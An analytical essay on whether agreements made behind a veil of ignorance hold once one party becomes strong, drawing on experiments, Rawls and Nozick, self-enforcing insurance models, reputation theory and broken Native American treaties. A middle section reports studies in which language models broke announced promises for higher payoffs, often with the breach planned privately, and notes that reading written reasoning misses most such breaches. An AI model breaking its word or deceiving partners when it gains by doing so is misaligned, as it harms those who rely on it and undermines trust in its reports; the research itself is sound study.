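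The evidence that agreeing behind a veil makes people share more is mixed. Agreeing had a large effect in the four-player game, a clear effect among the pairs, and no effect in the two experiments on generations. To learn what an agreement adds, an assessor should compare what people do after agreeing with what the same people would have done without an agreement.

### Imagining an agreement alone

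People can also reason from behind a veil of ignorance without making an agreement with anyone. Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020), in *Does impartial reasoning matter in economic decisions?*, asked subjects to do this before dividing money that they and a partner had produced, hoping they would put themselves in the position of the less fortunate partner. The exercise had no effect, and subjects did not try to correct the unjustified differences.

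A companion study, *Distributive Justice in the Lab* (Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo, 2020), compared this private exercise with an actual agreement between the subjects. Only the agreement led them to a fair rule and produced a significant amount of compliance.

A weak party that can appeal only to a hypothetical contract should not expect the strong party to comply at the rates seen after real agreements. Rawls and Gauthier might reply that they were describing what justice requires, and that a short laboratory exercise doesn't measure what a person can come to believe through long reflection.

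### Why people might keep their word

Several of these researchers explain the results with a model of conformity preferences, which Grimalda and Sacconi proposed in 2005. It adds a second motive to self-interest: a person wants to act on a principle that he or she helped to agree on, provided that others do so too. In the two-person version, which Faillo and colleagues set out, a person's total utility is

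V = U + λ(1 + f)(1 + g)

U is the utility of the money, and λ is how much the person cares about the principle. The index f measures the person's own conformity, from −1 for none to 0 for full, and g measures the conformity expected from the other person. Because the model multiplies the two terms, the second motive vanishes if either person does not conform at all.

The principle in the model is to maximise the product of everyone's payoffs, T. The index f compares the product that results from the person's choice with the highest and lowest products that he or she could have brought about:

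f = (T − T_max) / (T_max − T_min)

The four-player game can illustrate the model if the model is extended to more than two people. Suppose an active player values tokens at face value and expects the other two to ask for 15 tokens. The table shows the three possible requests.

| Request | Left for the fourth player | Product of payoffs | 1 + f | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 50,625 | 1 | 15 + λ |
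| 18 | 12 | 48,600 | 0.64 | 18 + 0.64λ |
| 20 | 10 | 45,000 | 0 | 20 |

A player whose λ is below about 3.1 asks for 20, one whose λ is above about 8.3 asks for 15, and anyone in between asks for 18. If the player expected half conformity from the others instead of full conformity, and nothing else changed, both thresholds would double. This is how the model accounts for the importance of expectations. The model also allows for people who care somewhat about the agreement and break it only a little. About a sixth of the players in the experiment asked for 18.

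The model is harder to apply when only one of two parties turns out strong. In the draw, the weak party has nothing to hand over, so the strong party cannot observe or predict its compliance. The strong party would have to believe that the weak one would have shared if their positions had been reversed. It will never find out whether this is true, and it has an interest in doubting it.

Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. According to theories of guilt aversion, people dislike falling short of what they believe others expect of them. Compliance should then depend on a player's beliefs about what the others expect, whereas in the conformity model it also depends on beliefs about what the others will do. In the four-player game, these two beliefs agreed for about nine in ten of those who had voted, so the experiment provided little evidence for choosing between the theories.

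The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm when they are aware of it, expect enough others to follow it, and believe that others think they should. On this view, an agreement is only one way to bring a norm to mind. Reshuffling the groups in the four-player game was meant to test whether awareness of the rule is enough to make people comply, but the small difference in compliance leaves the question open. In the experiment with pairs, the final screen reminded subjects of the rule they had agreed on and showed it in a different colour. That reminder may have raised compliance by itself, and a similar one would be easy to build into a real agreement.

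The small sums may also explain some of the compliance. Keeping one's word cost €2.50 in the four-player game and €2 in the game about generations, and many people might pay that to think well of themselves. Whether they would pay more depends on how the temptation to break their word grows with the stakes. If every amount in the draw were 100 times larger, the temptation would be ten times as large for a strong party with square-root utility but unchanged for one with logarithmic utility. If concern for the principle stays the same as the stakes grow, only the party with square-root utility becomes less reliable.

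The laboratory setting also removed some reasons for keeping an agreement. The players were anonymous and met only once, so they had no reputation to protect. Real parties usually have more to lose, so they may keep agreements more often than these players did.

### How reliable the other party has to be

Whether a compliance rate of 50% or 75% is good enough depends on the agreement. Suppose a party intends to share if it turns out strong, and thinks the other party would do the same with probability k. In the draw, its expected utility from the agreement is

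0.5 × 7.906 + 0.5 × [7.906k + 5(1 − k)] = 6.453 + 1.453k

This is better than the 7.5 it would expect without an agreement only if k is above 72%. A party that means to keep its word should therefore refuse to sign if it expects compliance as low as that seen in the four-player game or among the pairs. Signing would be barely worthwhile at the 76% seen in the game about generations.

In Forethought's contest for 10,000 units, the same party would need much less confidence that the other side would keep its promise. With logarithmic utility and even odds, agreeing to an even split is worth 1.849 + 1.849k to it, where k is the chance that the other side would share after winning. The contest alone is worth 2, so the party should sign if it thinks k is above about 8%. The threshold is this low because the loser would otherwise get only 1 unit.

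If both parties are equally unreliable, each gains from signing as long as compliance is above zero, because each benefits from its own breaches as well as being harmed by the other's. At 50% compliance, the gain in the draw is half of the original 0.406. A party that always keeps its word with one that doesn't does worse than this, and the other party benefits at its expense.

None of the experiments gives a value of k for governments or companies. They tested students deciding about their own pocket money. An official who breaks an agreement on behalf of a country may see this as a duty to the public, and other officials may be able to object.

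### Language models in a single round

Two studies from 2026 tested the narrower question of whether a language model does what it has announced when another action would give it a higher payoff. Every player in these games has the same options and knows this from the start, so no player agrees behind a veil and later learns that it is strong. Each player announces only its own action, so it doesn't receive a promise in return.

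Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six standard games with three to five players. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and its smaller mini and nano versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, and two sizes of Qwen3. Several of their developers have since released newer models. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, people who split a bill equally can each order a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone does better if all order the cheap dish than if all order the expensive one, but each person gains by ordering the expensive dish because the others share its cost. In another, Public Goods, players decide how much of their money to put into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among them.

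The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, averaged over models and games. Individual models averaged from 29% for the smaller Qwen3 to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

However, the researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models make them, so that every model would face the same situations. In the prompt, they told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. They also told it that its goal was to maximise its final payout. A model that took this instruction literally had no reason to keep to its announcement.

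The overall rate also depends on which announcements the researchers assigned. A player that always ordered the expensive dish would depart from half of them, because the other half were for that dish. A player that never contributed to the pool would depart from 83%, because five of the six possible announcements, which ran from zero to five tokens, promised a contribution. GPT-5 broke every promise to cooperate in these two games and kept every promise not to, so its rates were exactly 50% and 83%.

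Some of the broken promises harmed nobody. In the Weakest Link game, the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so a player that has announced a high effort can gain by reducing it to the lowest level announced by the others, without hurting them. When a model could gain only by hurting the group, it did so in 38.4% of cases on average, though that average includes games where such opportunities are rare. In three-player games of the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, every profitable breach hurts the others. The rates Shi and colleagues report imply that the models broke about 70% of the promises they could gain by breaking in the first game and about 67% in the second. Of the choices in the study, these are the most similar to a strong party's decision whether to share.

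The smaller Qwen3 model kept every announcement in Public Goods, but this may owe as much to weak calculation as to any tendency to keep promises. In the Weakest Link game, chances to gain without hurting anyone arose in about 83% of scenarios, and the model took them in only 3% to 6%.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken announcements. For most of the models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of going back on an announcement. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the models pursuing the payoff without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving, but they note that a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its choice. Searching the reasoning for intent to deceive would have missed most of these breaches.

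### Language models over ten rounds

In the second study, the models wrote their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, a model planned privately, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic are now available.

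The table gives the percentage of announcements that the models broke when all five players were copies of the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| El Farol Bar (going out pays only if under half go) | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Tragedy of the Commons (overfishing ruins the lake) | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (one player must bear a cost for all) | 29 | 62 | 66 |
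| Public Goods | 26 | 20 | 88 |
| Weakest Link | 15 | 0 | 25 |

No model was consistently reliable or consistently unreliable across the games, so a good record in one setting is weak evidence about another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the Weakest Link game, but it had nothing to gain by breaking them. When all five players announce the highest effort and the others follow through, a player who makes less effort gets a lower payoff.

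Models could also break an announcement by cooperating either less or more than they had said they would. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all their announcements. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, like a strong party that promises to share and then keeps everything, while Llama did the reverse. The Llama players earned about 3 each per round and the GPT players 2, because the Llama players cooperated by ordering the cheap dish.

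Most breaches were planned. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke nearly all their announcements, the model's private plan included the breach more than 90% of the time. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the model intended to do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. An exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of its breaches were in the plan and it made most of them after hearing the other announcements.

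Repetition often made the models more honest without making them more cooperative. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second. Its earnings stayed at 2 throughout because it kept ordering the expensive dish and just began to say so. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 97% of its announcements to 5%, but ended up contributing almost nothing. Claude became both more honest and more cooperative in that game. It broke all of its announcements in the first round and 8% in the last, by which time its earnings imply an average contribution of about 2 of its 5 tokens. When a model honestly announces that it won't cooperate, a weak party gets some warning but no insurance.

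When the researchers mixed different models, a player that believed the others' announcements could earn much less than they did. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama player among four Claude players earned 0.02 per round while the others earned 2.62, because it tended to order the cheap dish when they announced that they would. But when two Llama players played among three GPT-5.2 players, they earned more than the GPT-5.2 players. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination of models before relying on it, and warn against treating their rates as estimates of how deployed systems behave.

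A test that resembles the draw more closely could reuse the four-player game. The models would agree on a division, the experimenter would assign the roles at random, and the active players would then choose in private. Running the test with and without an instruction to maximise the payout would help separate a model's own tendency to keep agreements from its obedience to the prompt.

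## Setting terms that the strong party will still accept

If many people break agreements that nobody enforces, the parties could promise less, agreeing only to what each would still want to do after learning who is strong. Rawls placed a roughly similar condition on the parties behind his veil of ignorance. Economists have since worked out how much sharing is possible when nobody ever has to act against their own interest.

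### Rawls's strains of commitment

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) holds that the parties must avoid agreements "they can adhere to only with great difficulty". He calls this difficulty the strains of commitment. The parties' choice is final, so each party must have reason to believe they could honour the agreement even if the worst happened to them. Otherwise they have not signed in good faith.

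Someone who gambles alone can plan to do whatever it takes to recover if the gamble fails, but someone who makes an agreement has to accept the result. Rawls infers that people can rationally choose some things that they cannot agree to. By the same standard, a party that intends to keep all 100 units if it draws them cannot agree in good faith to share them.

However, Rawls uses the argument mainly on behalf of those who fare worst. Maximising average utility might require some people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives, or to lose their freedom, because others would gain more. Rawls doubts that people could keep such an agreement. Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, points out that this argument needs only the possibility that somebody will face a burden they cannot tolerate. It doesn't depend on maximin, which most commentators reject as a rule for rational choice.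 *Strains of commitment* (2015), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, adds that principles such as maximising average utility also make a society unstable, because people who grow up under them never come to support them for good reasons.

If Rawls's condition is that each individual could tolerate the burden, the strong party in the draw easily meets it. It keeps 62.5 units, two and a half times what the weak party would have had alone. But it would still prefer to have more, so an agreement can satisfy Rawls's condition and collapse once the parties learn who is strong.

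Rawls concedes that any principle may demand a large sacrifice from someone, and that those who benefit from clearly unjust institutions may find change hard to accept. But he says they will know that they could not have kept their position anyway, whereas the strong party in the draw knows that it can keep its own.

### Whether the better endowed would accept his terms

Rawls's difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. In defending it, he argued that everyone's well-being depends on cooperation, and that talented people can expect others to cooperate willingly only on reasonable terms. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, replied that the less talented also need the talented. If the less talented may insist on terms that give them as much as possible, so may the talented, and most people would find that demand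 outrageous coming from the talented. Nozick also thought Rawls was wrong to compare his terms with no cooperation at all. The talented would do much better than that by cooperating only with each other, so they should compare Rawls's terms with that arrangement. According to *Nozick on the difference principle* (Gläser, 2023), most of the later debate concentrated on Nozick's wider attack on "patterned" theories of justice instead of this objection.

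Rawls answers that nobody deserves their natural talents, so the more fortunate should regard themselves as already compensated by advantages they had no prior claim to. Giving weight to their further gains would favour them "twice over". He developed the point in *Justice as Fairness*, which Otsuka (2025) discusses in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. Rawls's argument there starts from an equal division. Higher pay for the talented can increase production enough to benefit everyone, but only up to a point. After that, in what he calls the conflict segment, one group can gain only if the other loses. The difference principle is an agreement to stop at that point. Rawls notes that the more advantaged are better placed to go past it, so they show their commitment to reciprocity by publicly accepting the limit.

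Thomas Pogge (1994), in *An egalitarian law of peoples*, offers another reply on Rawls's behalf. Nozick treats free-market institutions as the natural starting point and Rawls's as a demand on the gifted. Pogge replies that if Rawls's institutions are demanding because the gifted would do better under a free market, then a free market is also demanding on the less gifted, because they would do much better under Rawls's institutions.

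These replies may persuade a strong party that wants to be fair, but they don't give a purely self-interested one a reason to stay. Rawls measures gains from an equal division, but after the draw the strong party can measure them from the 100 units it holds. The total is fixed at 125, so every change to the split is in the conflict segment, where one party gains only if the other loses. Pogge's symmetry holds between two systems that a society might choose, whereas after the draw the strong party can get the outcome it prefers by not paying.

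### Sharing that enforces itself

Economists usually start from what each party could get by leaving. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied the best self-enforcing contract between a firm and a worker who could both leave at any time and trade at the going wage, which varied randomly. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, applied the idea to two self-interested households with independent incomes, and worked out the best mutual insurance the households could sustain by dealing with each other repeatedly.

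A party will make a payment if the temptation to refuse it is no greater than the discounted value of continued sharing. When every future period offers the same prospects, this means

u(y) − u(y − t) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × G

Here y is what the strong party holds, t is the payment and δ is the discount factor. G is the average utility per period that a party expects to gain from sharing. The left side is the temptation. The fraction δ/(1 − δ) equals δ + δ² + δ³ + …, the total weight of all future periods.

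Suppose the parties in the running example draw again every period at even odds, and any breach ends all sharing for good. Under equal sharing, the temptation is 2.094 and G is 0.406. The strong party pays only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 5.16, so δ must be at least about 0.838.

If δ is 0.8, continued equal sharing is worth only 4 × 0.406, or about 1.62, and the strong party will keep everything. But the parties can still agree on a smaller payment. For a payment of t, the condition is

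10 − √(100 − t) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [½√(100 − t) + ½√(25 + t) − 7.5]

At δ = 0.8, the largest payment that satisfies it is about 28.4 units. The table gives the results for other discount factors. The last column compares the ex ante gain with the gain from equal sharing.

| Discount factor | Largest payment | Weak party then has | Share of full ex ante gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 or less | 0 | 25 | 0% |
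| 0.70 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 34% |
| 0.75 | 16.9 | 41.9 | 72% |
| 0.80 | 28.4 | 53.4 | 95% |
| 0.838 or more | 37.5 | 62.5 | 100% |

If the parties reduce the payment by about a quarter, from 37.5 to 28.4, they lose only 5% of the gain, because the first units help the weak party most and hurt the strong party least. A promise of 37.5 at the same discount factor would fail and leave them with nothing. Parties that are unsure of each other's patience should therefore promise somewhat less than equal shares.

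If δ is two thirds or less, the strong party won't make even a tiny payment. Paying the first unit lowers the strong party's utility by about 1/20 and raises the weak party's by about 1/10. Each party is equally likely to pay or receive in any later period, so the strong party expects to gain half the difference, or 1/40, per period. Those later gains outweigh the immediate loss only if δ/(1 − δ) is above 2, which requires δ to be above two thirds.

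The discount factor also has to include the chance that the relationship will end. If parties would otherwise give the next period a weight of 0.95 but think there is a 10% chance that it won't happen, their effective discount factor is 0.855, which is just enough for equal sharing. At a 15% chance it is about 0.81, which is too low. If everyone knows which period will be the last, the strong party will not pay in that period. It then has nothing to lose by refusing in the period before, and the same reasoning rules out sharing in every earlier period.

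### Payments that work partly as loans

The parties can sometimes share more if later payments depend on earlier ones. In Coate and Ravallion's model, households always make the same transfer when the same incomes occur. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) drops this restriction, so a household can be rewarded later for helping now.

In the original draw, this makes no difference once sharing has begun, because one party is always strong. But suppose that both parties receive 62.5 units in a third of periods, on average, and that δ is 0.8. If only the strong party ever pays, it will pay at most about 12 units. If the party that last received help also pays back about 9.5 units in every period of equal draws until the next unequal one, the strong party will pay up to about 20.

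Ligon and colleagues call such arrangements "quasi-credit". They resemble loans, but villagers keep no written records, ask for no collateral, and may delay or forgive a debt when times are hard. The best arrangement follows a rule that Thomas and Worrall had found for wages. For each combination of incomes, there is a range of divisions that both households will accept. The households keep the previous period's division, measured by the ratio of their marginal utilities, if it is still in the range. Otherwise, they change it by the smallest amount that brings it back in.

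*Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) showed that sufficiently patient parties should end up sharing all their risk in the long run, while the best arrangement that less patient parties can sustain always leaves some risk unshared. In one of Ligon and colleagues' examples, each of two households has a 10% chance per period of losing half its income. They cannot share any risk if δ is below 0.855, and can share all of it only if δ is above 0.965. Both thresholds are higher than in the draw, where help is needed in every period.

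So far, a party that broke the agreement had to go without insurance. But several strong parties might leave together and insure each other, much as Nozick imagined the talented cooperating among themselves. In *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, Bold criticizes the standard models for assuming that a whole group can coordinate but a part of it cannot. Suppose a large group pools its draws, so that everyone gets 62.5 units each period. Two strong members who left and pooled only with each other would have an expected utility of 7.703 per period, compared with 7.906 in the group. If they could rely on each other after leaving, their discount factor would have to be at least about 0.91 for them to stay, instead of 0.838.

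The ability to save also weakens the threat of exclusion. A party that stores some of its 100 units for a bad year partly insures itself, so it has less to lose by leaving. Ligon and colleagues note that savings can instead help sustain an agreement, for example if a household deposits some with others as a bond.

### When the strong party stays strong

All this depends on the strong party expecting to be weak again. Suppose the parties draw once and keep their positions permanently, with one receiving 100 units in every period and the other 25. The strong party never needs help, so for any payment t, continued sharing gives it √(100 − t) in each later period, less than the 10 it would have alone. The right side of the constraint is negative, so no discount factor below 1 satisfies it, however small the payment. A more patient strong party has even more reason to break the agreement, because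 it gives more weight to future payments.

For cases between these extremes, let q be the chance that whoever is strong now will be strong again next period. Some sharing is possible only if δ is above 1/(2 − q), and equal sharing requires a higher δ.

| Chance of staying strong | δ needed for any sharing | δ needed for equal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 0.667 | 0.838 |
| 75% | above 0.800 | 0.912 |
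| 90% | above 0.909 | 0.963 |
| 99% | above 0.990 | 0.996 |
| 100% | impossible | impossible |

A strong party with a 90% chance of staying strong each period stays strong for ten periods on average. If its discount factor δ is 0.9, it will not share anything, though the same party would share equally if the roles were redrawn each period at even odds.

Rawls made a related point against the economist Francis Edgeworth, who argued that self-interested people would accept utilitarian policies because their gains and losses would even out over many decisions. For that to work, Rawls wrote, people would have to move between social positions at random and live long enough for the results to average out, but "clearly society is not a stochastic process of this type". His objection also applies to self-enforcing insurance between parties whose positions rarely change. Ken Binmore argues that people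 can go back behind the veil of ignorance repeatedly, which would make the roles less permanent, but a strong party would have to agree to go back.

Informal insurance is common where nobody can be sure of staying strong, which fits this account. The economist Marcel Fafchamps observes that it tends to arise where each person's survival would be extremely uncertain without it, and that even in rich countries people help each other more when war or natural disaster strikes.

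### Evidence from three Indian villages

Farming villages are a good place to test the theory, because a household's income can rise one year and fall the next, and neighbours deal with each other for decades. If villagers shared all their risk, a household's consumption would depend on the village's total harvest rather than its own. The economist Robert Townsend had found this was nearly true in parts of southern India, but households with higher incomes in a given year still consumed somewhat more. Ligon and colleagues asked whether the temptation to break agreements could explain why.

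They used six years of data on 106 households in three villages, Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara. They compared four models: no sharing, full sharing, self-enforcing sharing with fixed transfers, and self-enforcing sharing in which transfers depend on the past. For each household, they treated the rest of the village as a single partner. They predicted the household's consumption in later years from its first-year consumption and from incomes. They chose the discount factor, degree of risk aversion and penalty for breach that best fit the data.

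The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual consumption, both in logarithms.

| Model | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Full sharing | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Self-enforcing, fixed transfers | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Self-enforcing, history-dependent | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The two self-enforcing models fit best in every village, partly because they have more parameters to adjust than full sharing does. The difference in fit between these two models is small, so these figures alone are weak evidence that villagers' transfers work partly as loans.

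The history-dependent model did better at explaining year-to-year changes. When a household's share of village income changed, about 28% of the change carried over to its share of consumption in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to changes instead of levels, it predicted about 12.5%, 12.5% and 13%. They describe this as very much in line with the data, though the prediction for Aurepalle is less than half the actual figure. Across the three villages together, the model's remaining errors were almost unrelated to income, so it accounts for the pattern Townsend had found.

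But this version overestimated how much wealthier households consumed, and so predicted too much inequality. Those households may have given away more than self-interest required, which would be good news for weak parties, or they may have been saving. Reported income exceeded consumption in every village in every year, by 18% to 189%, and the researchers left saving out by scaling incomes down to match consumption. The researchers also suggest that richer households may be more averse to risk than the model assumes, or that larger households may need less per person.

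The estimates differ on whether people kept their agreements partly because of a penalty beyond losing the insurance, which might be social pressure or a reprimand from the village council. This penalty was equivalent to losing between 12% and 21% of consumption in every period in the version fitted to levels, but was close to zero in the version fitted to changes. The study therefore supports the idea that the temptation to break agreements limits sharing, but doesn't establish whether a strong party with no neighbours to answer to would share as much.

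### What the weak party gives up

Terms that the strong party will always accept give the weak party the smallest share when it most needs protection. Suppose the parties have been sharing as much as they can at a discount factor of 0.8, and then one unexpectedly draws 400 units, which nobody expects to happen again. Continued sharing is worth about 1.54 in utility to that party, so it will give up at most 59 units, while equal sharing would require 187.5. After a transfer of 59 units, the weak party would have about 20% of the total, compared with 43% after an ordinary draw.

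A large gap between strong and weak does not by itself prevent sharing. If the parties drew 120 and 5 units in every period instead of 100 and 25, equal sharing would need a discount factor of only 0.70, because each would have more to fear from being weak next time. The weak party gets nothing when the gap is both large and lasting, as it presumably would be if one party had a decisive advantage.

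Before the winner was certain, the two sides in Forethought's contest for 10,000 units could keep the favoured side from leaving the agreement by adjusting the shares as the odds changed. But the trailing side could keep at most 3,690 units once the favoured side's chance of winning reached 95%, and at most 880 at 99%. If the contest continued until one side had certainly won, the loser would get only what it would have got without an agreement.

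Smaller promises are more useful when the strong party would lose something besides future insurance by breaching. Suppose that, in the single draw, breaking the agreement would do the strong party damage worth 10 of its 100 units. It would refuse to pay 37.5 but would be willing to pay up to 10. A payment of 10 would leave the weak party with 35 units and provide about half of the full ex ante gain, for little more than a quarter of the full payment. The damage could come from third parties who hear of the breach and stop dealing with the strong party, or from a penalty arranged in advance. But if the strong party has to pay in every period and would suffer the damage only once, the damage would secure only about 1 unit per period at a discount factor of 0.9.

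## Relying on reputation and retaliation

A strong party that will never need the weak party again may still need allies, customers or trading partners, who could stop trusting it if it breaks the agreement. The weak party may also still be able to retaliate. Both threats weaken as the strong party gains power over the people who could carry them out.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answers a character called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes limits the dispute to covenants that a government will enforce and covenants that the other party has already carried out. An agreement made behind a veil is close to the second kind, because the weak party accepted the risk of turning out strong and owing the other, and was spared only by chance.

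Hobbes's reply has three premises:

1. Nobody can survive by their own strength alone. People are so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so everyone needs allies.
2. Someone who breaks a covenant shows others that he considers this reasonable. A group that understood him would not take him in, so he can join one only "by the errour of them that receive him".
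3. Nobody can count on other people's errors. A breach may turn out well through luck, but it was still a bad decision given what the breaker could foresee.

On these premises, breaking a covenant is a dangerous gamble. In the draw, if potential allies would leave the strong party with nothing after learning it had broken the covenant, the strong party should share whenever the chance of their finding out is above about 21%.

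The argument does not apply to a party with a decisive advantage, because it does not need allies. Hobbes seems to accept this. In a later chapter he derives God's right to rule from irresistible power, and adds that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule as he saw fit.

### How a reputation restrains a dishonest party

Reputation works in three steps. Others learn that a party broke an agreement. They infer what kind of party it is, and so how it would treat them. They then refuse dealings it would have valued.

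The inference is hard to explain if everyone already knows that a party cares only about its own payoff, because they would then learn nothing from a breach. They would also expect the party to break its word in a known last round, and that expectation would prevent cooperation in all the earlier rounds, as in the repeated draw.

Two papers from 1982 showed that a small doubt about the party's motives changes this: *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both study an established firm that threatens to start a price war against any rival entering its market, even though the war would cost it more than tolerating the rival. If rivals think there is a small chance that the firm enjoys fighting, even a firm that doesn't will fight the early entrants to scare off the rest.

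The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose a party will meet ten partners in turn, and each partner knows how the party treated the earlier ones. Each partner can give the party 10 units, which the party turns into 30, in exchange for a promise to return 20. If the party keeps its promise, both gain 10. If it breaks the promise, it gains 30 and the partner loses 10. A partner will therefore take part only if the chance of repayment is at least 50%.

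At the start, the partners think there is a 10% chance that the party is honest and always keeps its word. Otherwise, it is an opportunist that cares only about how many units it gets. The table shows what happens as long as the party has kept every promise.

| Round | Chance that the party is honest | Partner hands over the units | An opportunist keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10% | always | always |
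| 7 | 10% | always | 78% of the time |
| 8 | 12.5% | 67% of the time | 43% of the time |
| 9 | 25% | 67% of the time | 33% of the time |
| 10 | 50% | 67% of the time | never |

The figures come from reasoning backwards from the last round. In round 10, an opportunist has nothing left to protect and will break its promise, so the partner needs at least a 50% chance that the party is honest. In round 9, a kept promise must raise the partners' belief to that level. By Bayes' rule, their belief after a kept promise equals their belief before it divided by the overall chance that the party would keep it. The round 9 partner needs that overall chance to be at least 50%, so the belief beforehand must be at least 25%. The requirement halves with each earlier round, and with n rounds left it is (1/2)ⁿ.

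Through round 6, a 10% chance of honesty is enough for both the current partner and the next one to take part. An opportunist therefore keeps its word, because 10 units now and at least 30 later are better than 30 now and nothing afterwards. From round 7 to round 9, the next partner takes part only two thirds of the time. Keeping the promise brings 10 units now and a two-thirds chance of 30 later, which is worth the same as the 30 units from breaking it, so the opportunist sometimes keeps its word and sometimes doesn't.

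A very small chance that a party is really honest can support a long period of good behaviour. If that chance were one in a thousand and there were 100 rounds, an opportunist would keep its word in the first 90. The period would be shorter if partners needed more confidence. They might require a 72% chance of repayment, as would a party to the draw that means to keep its own word. With the original 10% chance of honesty, the risk of breach would then begin eight rounds from the end instead of four.

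In the table's first row, six kept promises leave the chance that a party is honest at 10%, because honest parties and opportunists behave identically in those rounds. A party's clean record from when it still needed its partners is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when it no longer needs them.

A large enough gain can also outweigh the value of a reputation. In round 1, the opportunist gains 10 units immediately if it keeps its promise and can expect another 80 from later rounds. If it had a single chance to seize more than 90 units, it would break its promise at once, even with nine rounds left.

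### Knowing that the game is over

Reputations work partly because people rarely know which of their dealings will be the last. But in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the end is sometimes obvious, such as when one side has become strong enough to betray the other without any realistic chance of retaliation.

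All three steps can fail against a party with a decisive advantage. It may be able to hide a breach until discovery no longer matters. Others may learn of the breach but conclude nothing about their own dealings with it, especially if the victims were strangers to them. And those who want to refuse to deal with it may have nothing it needs. Forethought makes this last point about great powers, which now have some reason to fear sanctions and a damaged reputation, but neither matters much to a state that can win a decisive advantage by breaking its word.

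However, a party far stronger than its partner may still need foreign traders, or the loyalty of its own soldiers and officials. Reputation then protects the weaker party only if these people would hold the breach against the stronger one.

### Treaties with Native American nations

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the treaties that European colonisers and their descendants broke with Native Americans as a historical example of a last round. Once the tribes could no longer resist, settlers who had decided they wanted the land after all drove them off it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the governments responsible had no spotless reputation to lose, and may have cared little about betraying foreigners who no longer threatened them.

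The Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980) describes one such case. In 1866 and 1867, Sioux led by Red Cloud fought the US Army over a road and forts in the Powder River country. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States made peace and agreed to abandon the forts. The United States also reserved a large territory for the Sioux, including the Black Hills, and promised that no surrender of this land would be valid unless three quarters of their adult men signed.

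An army expedition found gold in the Black Hills in 1874. The army tried to keep miners out, but in November 1875 President Grant decided that it should stop. In the war of 1876, the Sioux and their allies won at Little Bighorn but soon had to surrender. They then depended on government rations, and Congress made further rations conditional on their giving up the Black Hills. Only about 10% of the adult men signed the agreement, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

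This history fits the last-round account quite well. The United States made the promise when fighting was costly, and broke it when gold had made breaking it more tempting and the Sioux had lost most of their power to retaliate. Congress had also stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871, so the United States had no future treaties of this kind to protect.

But the United States still faced some outside constraints in 1877, because it traded and negotiated with European powers that could have treated the breach as a warning about its promises to them. They had little reason to, since a government that breaks its agreements with a people it regards as its subjects may still keep its agreements with Britain. So the case is evidence that reputation fails to prevent a breach when third parties don't care about the victim, even if they could punish the breach.

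Third parties had mattered more earlier. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how Native peoples around the Great Lakes and French, later British, officials accommodated one another for more than a century because neither side could impose its will. Native nations could also play one empire off against another. After the War of 1812, Britain no longer offered them an effective alternative to the United States, and the accommodation collapsed.

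Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and that some of the tribes concerned still exist. The Treaty of Canandaigua, which the United States signed with the Six Nations of the Haudenosaunee in 1794, is a partial example. The federal government still delivers cloth under the treaty every year, but the whole annual payment is only $4,500. The treaty also promised never to disturb the Seneca in their land. That promise was harder to keep, and the government broke it in the 1960s by flooding about 10,000 acres of the land behind the Kinzua Dam.

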